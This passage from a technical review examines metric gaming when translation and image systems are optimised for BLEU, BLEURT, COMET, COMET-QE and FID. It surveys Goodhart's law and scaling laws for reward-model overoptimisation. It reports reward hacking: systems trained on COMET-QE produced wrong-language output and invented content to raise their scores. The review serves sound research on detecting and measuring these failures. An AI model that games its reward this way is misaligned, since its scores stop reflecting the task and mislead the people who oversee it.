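$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}.$$

Results were best with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6. Likelihood training pulls the system towards the reference and away from producing a hotel review for every input.

The other repair was to train on two metrics together, combining BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the words of two sentences by their vectors. A universal translation for BLEURT then also has to score well on the second metric.

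Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the outputs to check for repeated translations. The maximum for 3,003 test sentences is $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$ bits, reached when every output is different. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, the same as using about 96 different sentences equally often. Both combinations brought the entropy back to 11.55 bits.

### Wrong numbers and names

COMET has a less obvious weakness in detecting wrong numbers. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) tested translation between English and German, using COMET to choose among 100 sampled translations of each sentence. In one source sentence, a musician left a band in 1970, but the chosen translation gives the year as 1980. COMET selected translations with such errors even though most of the samples had the right numbers.

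They then checked every number that appeared in a source sentence or its chosen translation. About 4.4% were genuine errors when the translation was chosen using BLEU, compared with 7.2% using a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% using a 2021 version.

To find out why, they changed one detail of a correct translation at a time and measured the drop in its average COMET score against the samples. For German to English, replacing a random noun with another lowered the score by 0.320, but replacing a number lowered it by only 0.064. The gap remained when they compared against human translations instead of samples (0.496 and 0.111), so poor samples were not the main cause.

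Beam search made fewer number errors than any of the MBR methods, so COMET's weakness in detecting them may do little harm when people use it to grade ordinary output, but it matters more when they use COMET to choose the output. Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that COMET's training data contained too few wrong numbers and names. They retrained it with about 61,000 examples in which they had altered a number or name and lowered the rating. This helped, but selecting with BLEU still got more numbers right in both translation directions.

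These findings make COMET's stability under MRT less reassuring. Yan and colleagues looked for large drops in other metrics, which an occasional wrong year in a translation would hardly cause.

### Rewards without a reference

Some learned metrics rate a translation using only the source sentence, without a reference translation, which is called quality estimation. Developers could then train on any text in the source language without paying for human translations. But without a reference, whether the reward favours correct translations depends entirely on how well the metric has learned both languages.

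He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tried this with COMET-QE, a reference-free relative of COMET. Their system wrote eight translations of each sentence, and the algorithm trained it on the one with the highest reward. In three of four settings, the reward kept rising while BLEURT, which played no part in the training, eventually fell. These are the results for the worst setting:

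| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 |

The average COMET score rose even though COMET compares outputs with reference translations. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found that many were in the wrong language. They suspect that COMET and the closely related COMET-QE are both vulnerable to this error, which would make COMET a poor check on a system trained with COMET-QE.

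In one example, the reward favoured worse translations. A correct English translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky got a reward of 2.84. A version that added a list of invented drinking advice got 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English got 4.58. Such errors were rare at first, but each one that won the comparison became a training example, so they could spread quickly.

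He et al. fixed much of this by rejecting any output that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. In the worst setting, BLEURT then rose from 59.4 to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4. These rules don't catch invented content of a normal length, and automatic language detection is unreliable for languages with very little text.

Professional translators also compared the system's translations before and after training with these rules. They judged the new translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English. Training without the rules had already improved the average BLEURT for this group of languages, so the results support quality estimation as a reward but don't test the rules where they were most needed.

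Freitag and colleagues had already found direct evidence of the danger in human ratings. From the same 1,000 samples per sentence, they picked the translation with the highest COMET-QE score. Professional translators rated beam search 4.47 out of 6 on average, but rated the translations picked using two versions of COMET-QE only 4.05 and 3.44. Some of these translations were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding with BLEURT reached 4.67 with the same candidates. Freitag and colleagues explain that MBR decoding compares the samples with one another, so an unrelated sentence gets a low average score.

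### Reinforcement learning since 2025

*R1-T1* (2025) applies the same idea to large language models. It trains a model to reason before it translates, with one reward for following the required format and another from COMET, which compares the translation with a reference. The paper warns that COMET's continuous scores may make training unstable and slow, and may even lower performance. Its training algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward, much as MRT does.

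Other researchers combine a metric with fixed rules, as He and colleagues did. *RIVAL* (2025), which proposes iterative, adversarial reinforcement learning for translation, cites MT-R1-Zero as an example of this mixed reward. The paper also warns of reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward to score higher while neglecting the real task.

This problem persists with newer metrics. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects cases in which MetricX, a more recent learned metric, misjudges translations, and reports that these errors lead to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The errors are of many kinds, so rules about length and language alone are unlikely to catch them all.

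## The case for using several image feature spaces, or one that adapts

Learned translation metrics replaced word matching with a network trained on human ratings. The corresponding proposal for images still compares sets of feature vectors but computes them with a different network. Inception-v3 was trained to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories. This training required features that distinguish one breed of dog from another, but it did little to encourage features that represent whether a dog has four legs.

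### What the Inception network overlooks

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, used gradients to map which parts of a picture affect the Fréchet distance most. With Inception features, the most important regions of a portrait were typically outside the face, and those of a bedroom were concentrated on a single object. The regions were similarly narrow with ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on many more categories. With DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, they usually covered the layout of the whole scene as well as the main objects.

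They then tested the metrics against human judgement, using 41 generators across four datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms). More than 1,000 paid participants gave about 207,000 responses. In each trial, a participant saw one image and decided whether it was real or generated. A generator was rated more realistic if people misjudged its images more often.

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps, fooled people more often than any other type of model on three of the datasets and did about as well as GANs on faces. However, FID often ranked GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric computed from Inception features correlated strongly with the human results. The Fréchet distance matched those results much better when Stein and colleagues computed it from the features of DINOv2, MAE or a large version of CLIP.

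FID also depends on variety, which these participants did not judge, so the diffusion models might have scored worse because their images were too similar. Stein and colleagues checked this by measuring variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN was much further from the variety of real photographs than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID.

However, DINOv2 may have had an advantage unrelated to its features. Stein and colleagues used the settings and checkpoint with the lowest FID for every generator, while DINOv2 was too new for anyone to have optimised these generators for it. A metric that nobody has optimised yet could agree better with people's judgements for that reason alone.

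### Changing the formula as well

Jayasumana's team replaced both the Inception features and the assumption that features follow a normal distribution. Their metric, CMMD, takes features from CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions, and compares them by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This starts from a measure of how similar two feature vectors are,

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

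which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With $x$ and $x'$ for two real images and $y$ and $y'$ for two generated ones, the squared distance is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, a real image and a generated image are on average as similar as two images from the same set, so the terms cancel. The earlier source that outputs only −1 and +1 has a Fréchet distance of zero from a standard bell curve. But with $\sigma = 1$, the squared MMD between them is 0.577 + 0.568 − 1.101, or about 0.044, so MMD detects the difference.

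Jayasumana's team also tested the metrics on Muse, a text-to-image generator that refines each picture in steps. They compared the full version with one that stopped early, using the same random seeds and 1,633 prompts, with three raters for each pair of images:

| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
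| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

KID combines Inception features with a form of MMD, and it gave the same wrong result as FID, so changing the formula without changing the features did not fix the error, at least for this one pair of generators.

Stein and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. For any given network, the Fréchet distance and a distance like KID ranked the generators almost identically. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports a similar result for generated text. Four distances computed with the same feature network gave nearly the same rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.97, but changing the network substantially changed the ranks of several generators. The distance formula may matter more in training, because an optimiser can search for distributions that a particular formula fails to distinguish. In the comparison by Zhang and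 colleagues, six methods trained the same generator on the same features with noticeably different results.

CLIP features also have gaps. Stein and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates on a few main objects, perhaps because captions rarely describe texture. *Gram-MMD* (2026), which proposes a texture-based metric, reports that CMMD can confuse real and synthetic driving scenes because it focuses on what a picture depicts.

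### Training on other feature spaces

A network that is good for grading generators may still be a poor training target, as TERp was for translation. Yang and colleagues tested this directly by training pMF-B for 50 epochs on the Fréchet distance in different feature spaces:

| Feature space used in training | FID | FDr6 | FD ratio with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pMF-B) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
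| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 5.95 | 13.75 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on SigLIP2 gave the worst FID in the table and the best FDr6 of any single feature space. Someone choosing by FID would have rejected this model, even though the objects in its images looked better to the researchers.

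FDr6 includes the feature spaces used to train these models, so it does not evaluate them independently. The SigLIP2 ratio fell from 31.03 to 3.61 after training on SigLIP2, and that drop accounts for 58% of the improvement in FDr6. In principle, a generator could lower its FDr6 this way without improving in any other space.

The CLIP column is more informative because none of these models trained on CLIP. Training on SigLIP2 lowered the CLIP ratio by 53%, compared with 10% for training on Inception, so the gain extended beyond the training space. CLIP is not a fully independent check on SigLIP2, since both learned from pictures with text and may fail to capture similar features. But MAE learned from pictures alone, by filling in missing parts, and training on it lowered the CLIP ratio by 43%.

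Adding Inception to SigLIP2 lowered FID from 7.71 to 0.89, but the CLIP ratio, measured in a held-out feature space, worsened from 10.84 to 13.75. With MAE as a third space, FID stayed low and the other two scores were the best in the table.

Evaluating a generator in feature spaces it was trained on can also change its ranking. REPA-E had the best FDr6 of the published generators that Yang and colleagues compared, at 3.04. JiT-H beat it with 2.65 after training on the three spaces together. But on the three networks that JiT-H did not train on, REPA-E averaged 3.33 and JiT-H 4.44. This reversal comes entirely from CLIP, since JiT-H did slightly better than REPA-E with ConvNeXt-v2 and DINOv2. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how much weight CLIP should get.

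### A feature space that adapts

Gao and colleagues locate the problem elsewhere. They argue that any fixed set of feature spaces leaves some differences between real and generated images unpenalised, and that a generator can drift in those directions during training. Their method, AdvFD, keeps SigLIP2, Inception and MAE fixed and adds another network that changes as the generator does. The generator minimises

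$$D_{\text{fixed}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{adaptive}},$$

where $D_{\text{fixed}}$ combines the Fréchet distances in the three fixed spaces, $D_{\text{adaptive}}$ is the distance in the changing one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After every two generator steps, the extra network takes a step in the opposite direction, adjusting its features to make $D_{\text{adaptive}}$ larger. It learns features on which real and generated images still differ, and the generator then learns to remove the difference.

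An adaptive network can also reveal differences that means and covariances would otherwise miss. Suppose the network learns to square its input. The source that outputs only −1 and +1 now always gives 1, while the squares of numbers from the standard bell curve have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The Fréchet distance rises from 0 to 2, and a generator can reduce it only by spreading out its outputs.

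However, the extra network could also increase the distance just by making its features larger, without finding any new difference. Multiplying every feature by $c$ multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$. In the earlier example with one feature, the distance was 0.29. Multiplying that feature by 10 raises the distance to 29, although the images are the same.

Gao and colleagues prevent this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that the real images always have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between features. If $\psi(x)$ is the feature vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for real images, the whitened vector is

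$$\bar\psi(x) = (\psi(x) - \mu)(\Sigma + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $\epsilon = 0.001$ avoids dividing by a variance close to zero. With one feature, whitening amounts to subtracting the mean of the real data and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, this undoes the multiplication by 10 and brings the distance back to about 0.29.

Without whitening, the extra network's features grew by several orders of magnitude and the images degraded severely. JiT-B ended with an FID of 10.69, compared with 1.00 for ordinary FD-loss and 0.79 for AdvFD with whitening.

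AdvFD closely resembles a GAN, since one network is trained to find differences between real and generated images while the other is trained to remove them. But a GAN's discriminator gives each image a score, whereas the extra network in AdvFD gives each image a feature vector, and a fixed formula compares the vectors of the real and generated images. Gao and colleagues also tried adding a conventional discriminator, which scores small patches of each image, to FD-loss. With it, JiT-B's average ratio on the three held-out networks rose slightly, from 8.45 to 8.90, while AdvFD lowered it to 6.03.

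On those networks, AdvFD beat FD-loss by 29% for JiT-B, 41% for JiT-L and 34% for JiT-H, but by only 6% to 7% for the two larger pMF models. The JiT gains are probably a little inflated, because Gao and colleagues compared several weights and several versions of the extra network on the same held-out scores and used the best settings for JiT. But all four weights they tried beat FD-loss, so this selection can't explain the whole gain.

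When the extra network was frozen, AdvFD on JiT-B had a held-out average of 8.71, slightly worse than with FD-loss alone, so merely adding another feature space did not produce the improvement.

Inception was the best starting point for the extra network. Starting from SigLIP or MAE gave held-out averages of about 7.4. Gao and colleagues conclude that Inception causes problems in FID because it stays fixed, not because of its design. But the comparison is uneven, because memory limits allowed only a small part of SigLIP and MAE to adapt, while every parameter of Inception could change. Their result doesn't contradict Stein and colleagues, who tested how well a fixed Inception network evaluates finished generators.

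### Whether this only postpones the problem

An optimiser could exploit the six feature spaces in FDr6 much as it exploits one. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and the six networks together reduce it to 7,296 features. Any image can therefore be changed very slightly in more than 189,000 independent ways that, to a first approximation, leave all the features unchanged. People wouldn't notice most of these changes either, but they might notice some.

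The newer feature spaces already show some of the same problems as Inception. After training on three spaces, the largest pMF model had an MAE ratio of 0.35, much better than the 1 of real photographs, although voters still preferred the photographs. Training on one newer space can also worsen the score in another. JiT-L's MAE ratio rose from 8.07 in its original 50-step form to 27.68 after training on SigLIP2 alone, though part of that increase may come from generating images in a single pass.

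Yang and colleagues largely accept the objection. They expect all the networks they tested to miss some visible flaws, because every network discards some information, and they describe the search for better features as open-ended. They claim only that FDr6 is harder to mislead than FID alone. They ran their human study partly to check whether their models really looked better or whether they had found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric". The votes in favour of the post-trained models suggest that the gains were at least partly real at this level of optimisation pressure.

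Gao and colleagues reply that using more fixed networks adds computation to training and still leaves gaps the generator can exploit as it changes. An adaptive network can respond to a new flaw only if it can learn to represent it. AdvFD also limits how much the network changes at each step, so a generator might exploit a gap for some time before the network adapts. The evidence that an adaptive network works better comes from three other fixed networks and from sample images that Gao and colleagues selected. They report no human ratings, so it is unclear how much of AdvFD's gain people would see.

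## The case that every fixed proxy fails under enough pressure

The AdvFD paper's argument against fixed feature spaces can be extended to proxies in general. A fixed formula leaves out part of what people want, so it overrates some bad outputs. A strong enough optimiser will find those outputs, and a better metric would only delay the failure.

Taken literally, the claim that every fixed proxy fails under enough pressure is too strong. If a proxy never differs from the true value by more than $\delta$, the output with the highest proxy score is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one available, however hard the optimiser searches. A constant error does no harm because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant still ranks every output correctly.

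The general argument therefore depends on there being outputs that score far better on the proxy than their quality warrants. Such outputs exist for BLEU, the Inception score and FID, as the scrambled translations and the meaningless images with near-perfect scores showed. It is less clear whether ordinary optimisation reaches them, and how soon.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones.

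Regressional failure happens when a score is the true value plus random error. Picking the output with the highest score favours lucky errors as well as quality, so the chosen output is usually worse than its score suggests. Choosing translations with BLEURT fits this pattern fairly well, since the chosen translations were overrated but still better than those from beam search. But BLEURT's errors are not simply random, as the garbled hotel reviews showed.

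Extremal failure happens when optimisation produces outputs unlike the ones people used to check the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. The search for the highest BLEU fits this definition well, because long runs of matching words no longer came from correct translation. The near-perfect Inception scores fit it equally well.

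In causal failure, someone changes the score without changing what it stands for, like a teacher who alters the marks on a test. The fixed noise pattern that lowered FID is an example, though the distinction between causal and extremal failure is unclear here. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal type for interventions, not selection among existing possibilities. A generator trained to add the noise would be a causal case, while one that a developer picked from a huge pool for its low FID would be an extremal case, even if the two produced identical images.

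Adversarial failure fits these experiments least well because it requires another agent with its own goals, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An image generator trained on FID can produce bad images without having any goals, and the researchers who made adversarial images were testing the metric. A team that tunes for a publishable score while its readers want better images would be a closer case, but the experiments described so far don't show anyone doing this deliberately.

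The classification helps explain a failure after it happens, but it does not predict which type will occur or how much optimisation will cause it.

### Random error alone

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

$$\text{proxy} = \text{value} + \text{error},$$

where value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Best-of-n selection draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

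$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{proxy} = p] = \frac{p}{2}.$$

The proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The largest of 100 standard normal numbers averages about 2.51, so the winning proxy score averages $2.51\sqrt2 \approx 3.55$, and the winner's value averages half of that.

| Samples | Proxy score of the winner | Value of the winner | Value if one could select on value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
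| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and value keeps widening, but the value never falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general version, in which value accounts for a share $\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}))$ of any increase in the score. If the true value does fall, either the errors have a different distribution or something besides random error contributes to the decline.

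The proxy does become less informative at high scores in this example. Its correlation with value is 0.71 over all outputs, about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, and about 0.22 among the top 0.01%. This is Goodhart's law in the usual sense, but optimising the proxy still increases value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome benign. In weak cases, the goal never rises above some level below its maximum, and in strong cases, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. If the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. They show that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, the outcome stays benign even if the two are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

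### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose half of all images are good, with a value of +1, and half are bad, with a value of −1. A metric scores each image as its value plus a random error, and a developer keeps only the images above some score. The table gives the share of good images among those kept, for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, and the power-law error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for $x \ge 1$.

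| Score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.2% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 88.1% | 80.0% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 88.1% | 59.9% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 88.1% | 51.0% |

When the errors follow a power law, a threshold of 2 keeps about 56% of the images and works well. Raising the threshold to 10 keeps only the top 1%, which are hardly better than a random sample. An error of 11 is nearly as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is weak evidence that an image is good.

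Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{value} + \text{error} \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[\text{value}].$$

Extreme selection on the proxy ends up no better or worse than no selection. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and value has no upper limit, value instead rises indefinitely as selection increases.

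Kwa and colleagues also consider training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. This penalty may not prevent the failure when scores are heavy-tailed, even though staying close to a likelihood-trained system seems to protect minimum risk training. A model can behave as before almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an enormous score. This can raise the average score without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

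Heavy-tailed errors also make a high correlation less reassuring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when a proxy's correlation with the goal is $\rho$:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the smallest fraction of top scorers that one should keep. At a correlation of 0.99, which is what BLEU achieved in its original test, the limit is the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995.

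This limit shouldn't be applied directly to BLEU, because that correlation is based on only five data points and BLEU's errors can't follow a true power law. All three metrics have a best possible score, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out the kind of failure they describe. They also sampled scores from two chatbot reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails.

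A bounded score can still fail if bad outputs reach the top of its range, as they do for the Inception score. The heavy-tail theorem also assumes that errors are unrelated to value. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than chance if they vary most for bad outputs. In the example with good and bad images, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 for good images and 2 for bad ones. About 76% of the images that score above 1 are good, compared with 50% above 3 and 2% above 5. This seems a better description of metrics that are reliable for ordinary outputs but erratic for strange ones.

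Majka and El-Mhamdi found another case in which the dependence between the error and the goal matters. Large errors are more likely when the goal is low, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. A heavy tail is still a warning sign, but its thickness alone doesn't determine how bad the failure will be.

### A proxy that leaves something out

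The heavy-tail results treat a metric's mistakes as errors drawn at random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that completely ignores something people care about. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. They make these assumptions:

1. What people want, the utility, rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
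2. The attributes compete for limited resources. Beyond a certain point, increasing one means reducing another.
3. For any level of utility $u$, the possible states with at least that utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$.
4. At least one omitted attribute can fall very low before it reaches its minimum.
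5. The optimiser raises the proxy all the way to its highest possible value, or without limit if there is none.

Under these conditions, utility eventually falls to $u$ or below for any $u$, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds for any optimisation method.

As a small example, suppose people value an image by the sum of its texture $x$ and its anatomy $y$, while the metric counts only texture. The generator's limited capacity forces a trade-off, $e^x + e^y \le 2$. If it uses all its capacity, more texture has these effects:

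| Texture (the proxy) | Anatomy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 |

Optimising texture helps at first because a large gain costs little anatomy. Near the end, a tiny gain in texture ruins the anatomy.

The theorem would cover a property such as the number of a dog's legs only if the Inception network ignored legs completely, and the network may just represent them poorly. The headless dog improved when BigGAN trained on FID, which suggests that Inception's features represent some anatomy.

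The trade-off is also uncertain. A generator has a limited number of parameters, but one that uses them badly can improve texture and anatomy together. Training pMF-B on Inception features improved its scores in five other feature spaces, which suggests it still had room to improve both. During JiT-B's longer run, the distance in CLIP's feature space grew while the Inception distance shrank, which is closer to what we would expect from the theorem.

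FID fits the remaining assumptions less well. It is a distance, so it can't fall below zero, and a generator that matched the real statistics exactly could not improve its score by getting legs wrong. There is presumably also a limit to how bad a picture can be, so utility can't fall without end. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some damage to properties that FID ignores, but it doesn't prove that the damage will happen.

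Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the omitted attributes stay fixed, a suitable proxy for the others is safe to optimise. Small improvements can also be safe if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the time and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. Mixing a metric with likelihood training may similarly help by limiting how much the other qualities change.

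*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related argument from economics, where workers tend to neglect tasks that nobody measures. It calls this distortion of effort inevitable whenever the goal has more dimensions than the evaluation. For image generators, though, the size of the distortion would depend on how strongly the measured and unmeasured qualities trade off against each other.

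### Measured overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true score changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of chatbot answers. They then optimised answers for a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

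They measured distance from the original chatbot as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n selection the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

RL here means reinforcement learning on the proxy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy becomes misleading.

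For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the score peaked at $n = 100$, the whole gain would be gone at about $n = 5$ million, so the decline can be very slow when measured in samples. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failure, since simple random error can't cause a decline. But the gold standard and the proxy were the same kind of language model, and the gold standard may have had faults that people would notice.

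Later work supports the rise and fall but makes the exact formula less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted almost as well. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimised at a KL divergence that did not cause immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. Neither model size nor a universal KL limit therefore predicts the turning point.

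Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the data behind the proxy. With $M$ comparisons in the training data and a KL limit of $K$, it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\ K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, more optimisation brings no further benefit and may make the output worse. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, which raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It is relevant to learned metrics such as BLEURT, which also depend on limited human ratings, but less so to BLEU and FID, which are not fitted to human judgements.

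All these curves describe a fixed proxy. If developers instead collect new judgements and retrain the reward model $k$ times during optimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula implies an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$, provided the constants stay the same. Retraining reduces the harm from the misleading part of the proxy but doesn't remove ordinary random error.

### Where the turn comes

For best-of-n selection, Gui and colleagues reduce the question to a single curve. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of those at rank $u$, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The expected value of the best of $N$ is

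$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As $N$ grows, the result depends more on the very top of the ranking. More samples never hurt on average if $Q$ never falls, but if $Q$ falls near the top, selection can start to do harm once $N$ is large enough to reach that part.

Suppose a metric badly overrates one output in a million. A set of 100 samples will include such an output only about once in 10,000 tries, so the fault hardly affects the result of picking the best of 100. With a million samples, the chance of including one rises to 63%. A fault that would ruin an unlimited search can therefore have little effect at the amount of selection people actually use.

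The value can also change direction more than once. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They state that no bounded true score can change direction more than once under best-of-n, but this seems too strong. Suppose outputs are good between the 50th and 99.9th percentiles of the score and in the top 0.001%, and bad everywhere else. The chance of getting a good output is 50% with one sample, 99% with ten, 5.5% with 5,000 and nearly 100% with a million. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker rule that $V$ can't change direction more often than $Q$ does, which allows this example.

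Some evidence suggests that proxies often keep helping over the whole range in use. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets, then selected among them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported decline. When they were given only the answer, one combination clearly failed, with accuracy peaking at the best of 4 and falling 6 percentage points lower at the best of 256. In a larger public collection with 32 answers per question, failures were rare and all occurred in code generation.

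People judged some translations and images better after optimisation for BLEU, BLEURT or Fréchet distance. These results don't rule out failure under much higher pressure, but they are a strong argument against treating every gain in a proxy as suspect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly argue that for AI systems acting in complex environments, a fixed objective tends to end in catastrophe once capabilities are advanced enough, but limiting capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

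The general argument predicts that further optimisation should start to lower quality later when a proxy is more accurate at the top of its range, when its makers had more data, or when bad high-scoring outputs are harder to reach. It doesn't predict how many samples or training steps this would take for BLEU, the Inception score or FID. Estimating that from curves like those for reward models would require human ratings at several levels of optimisation.

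The number also wouldn't carry over from one method to another, because equal KL distances don't mean equal pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. The best-of-$n$ calculation also applies to scores for single outputs, but FID and the Inception score are computed on whole sets of images, so $n$ would have to count generators or checkpoints.

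A curve that is still rising doesn't show that a proxy will hold up under more pressure. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, results were still improving steadily at 512 samples with one kind of heavy-tailed error, although the theory implies that the gains must eventually disappear. They prove that no finite pool of outputs can rule out a decline at sample sizes larger than the pool.

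## Whether the metric or the optimiser is to blame

A bad result after training on a metric can look like Goodhart's law even when the metric is not at fault. BLEU and FID are both computed over thousands of sentences or images, but a training step usually relies on an estimate from far fewer. If the estimate is faulty, or the optimiser is too weak or unstable to raise the score, the bad output is poor evidence against the metric.

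### Translations that came out too short

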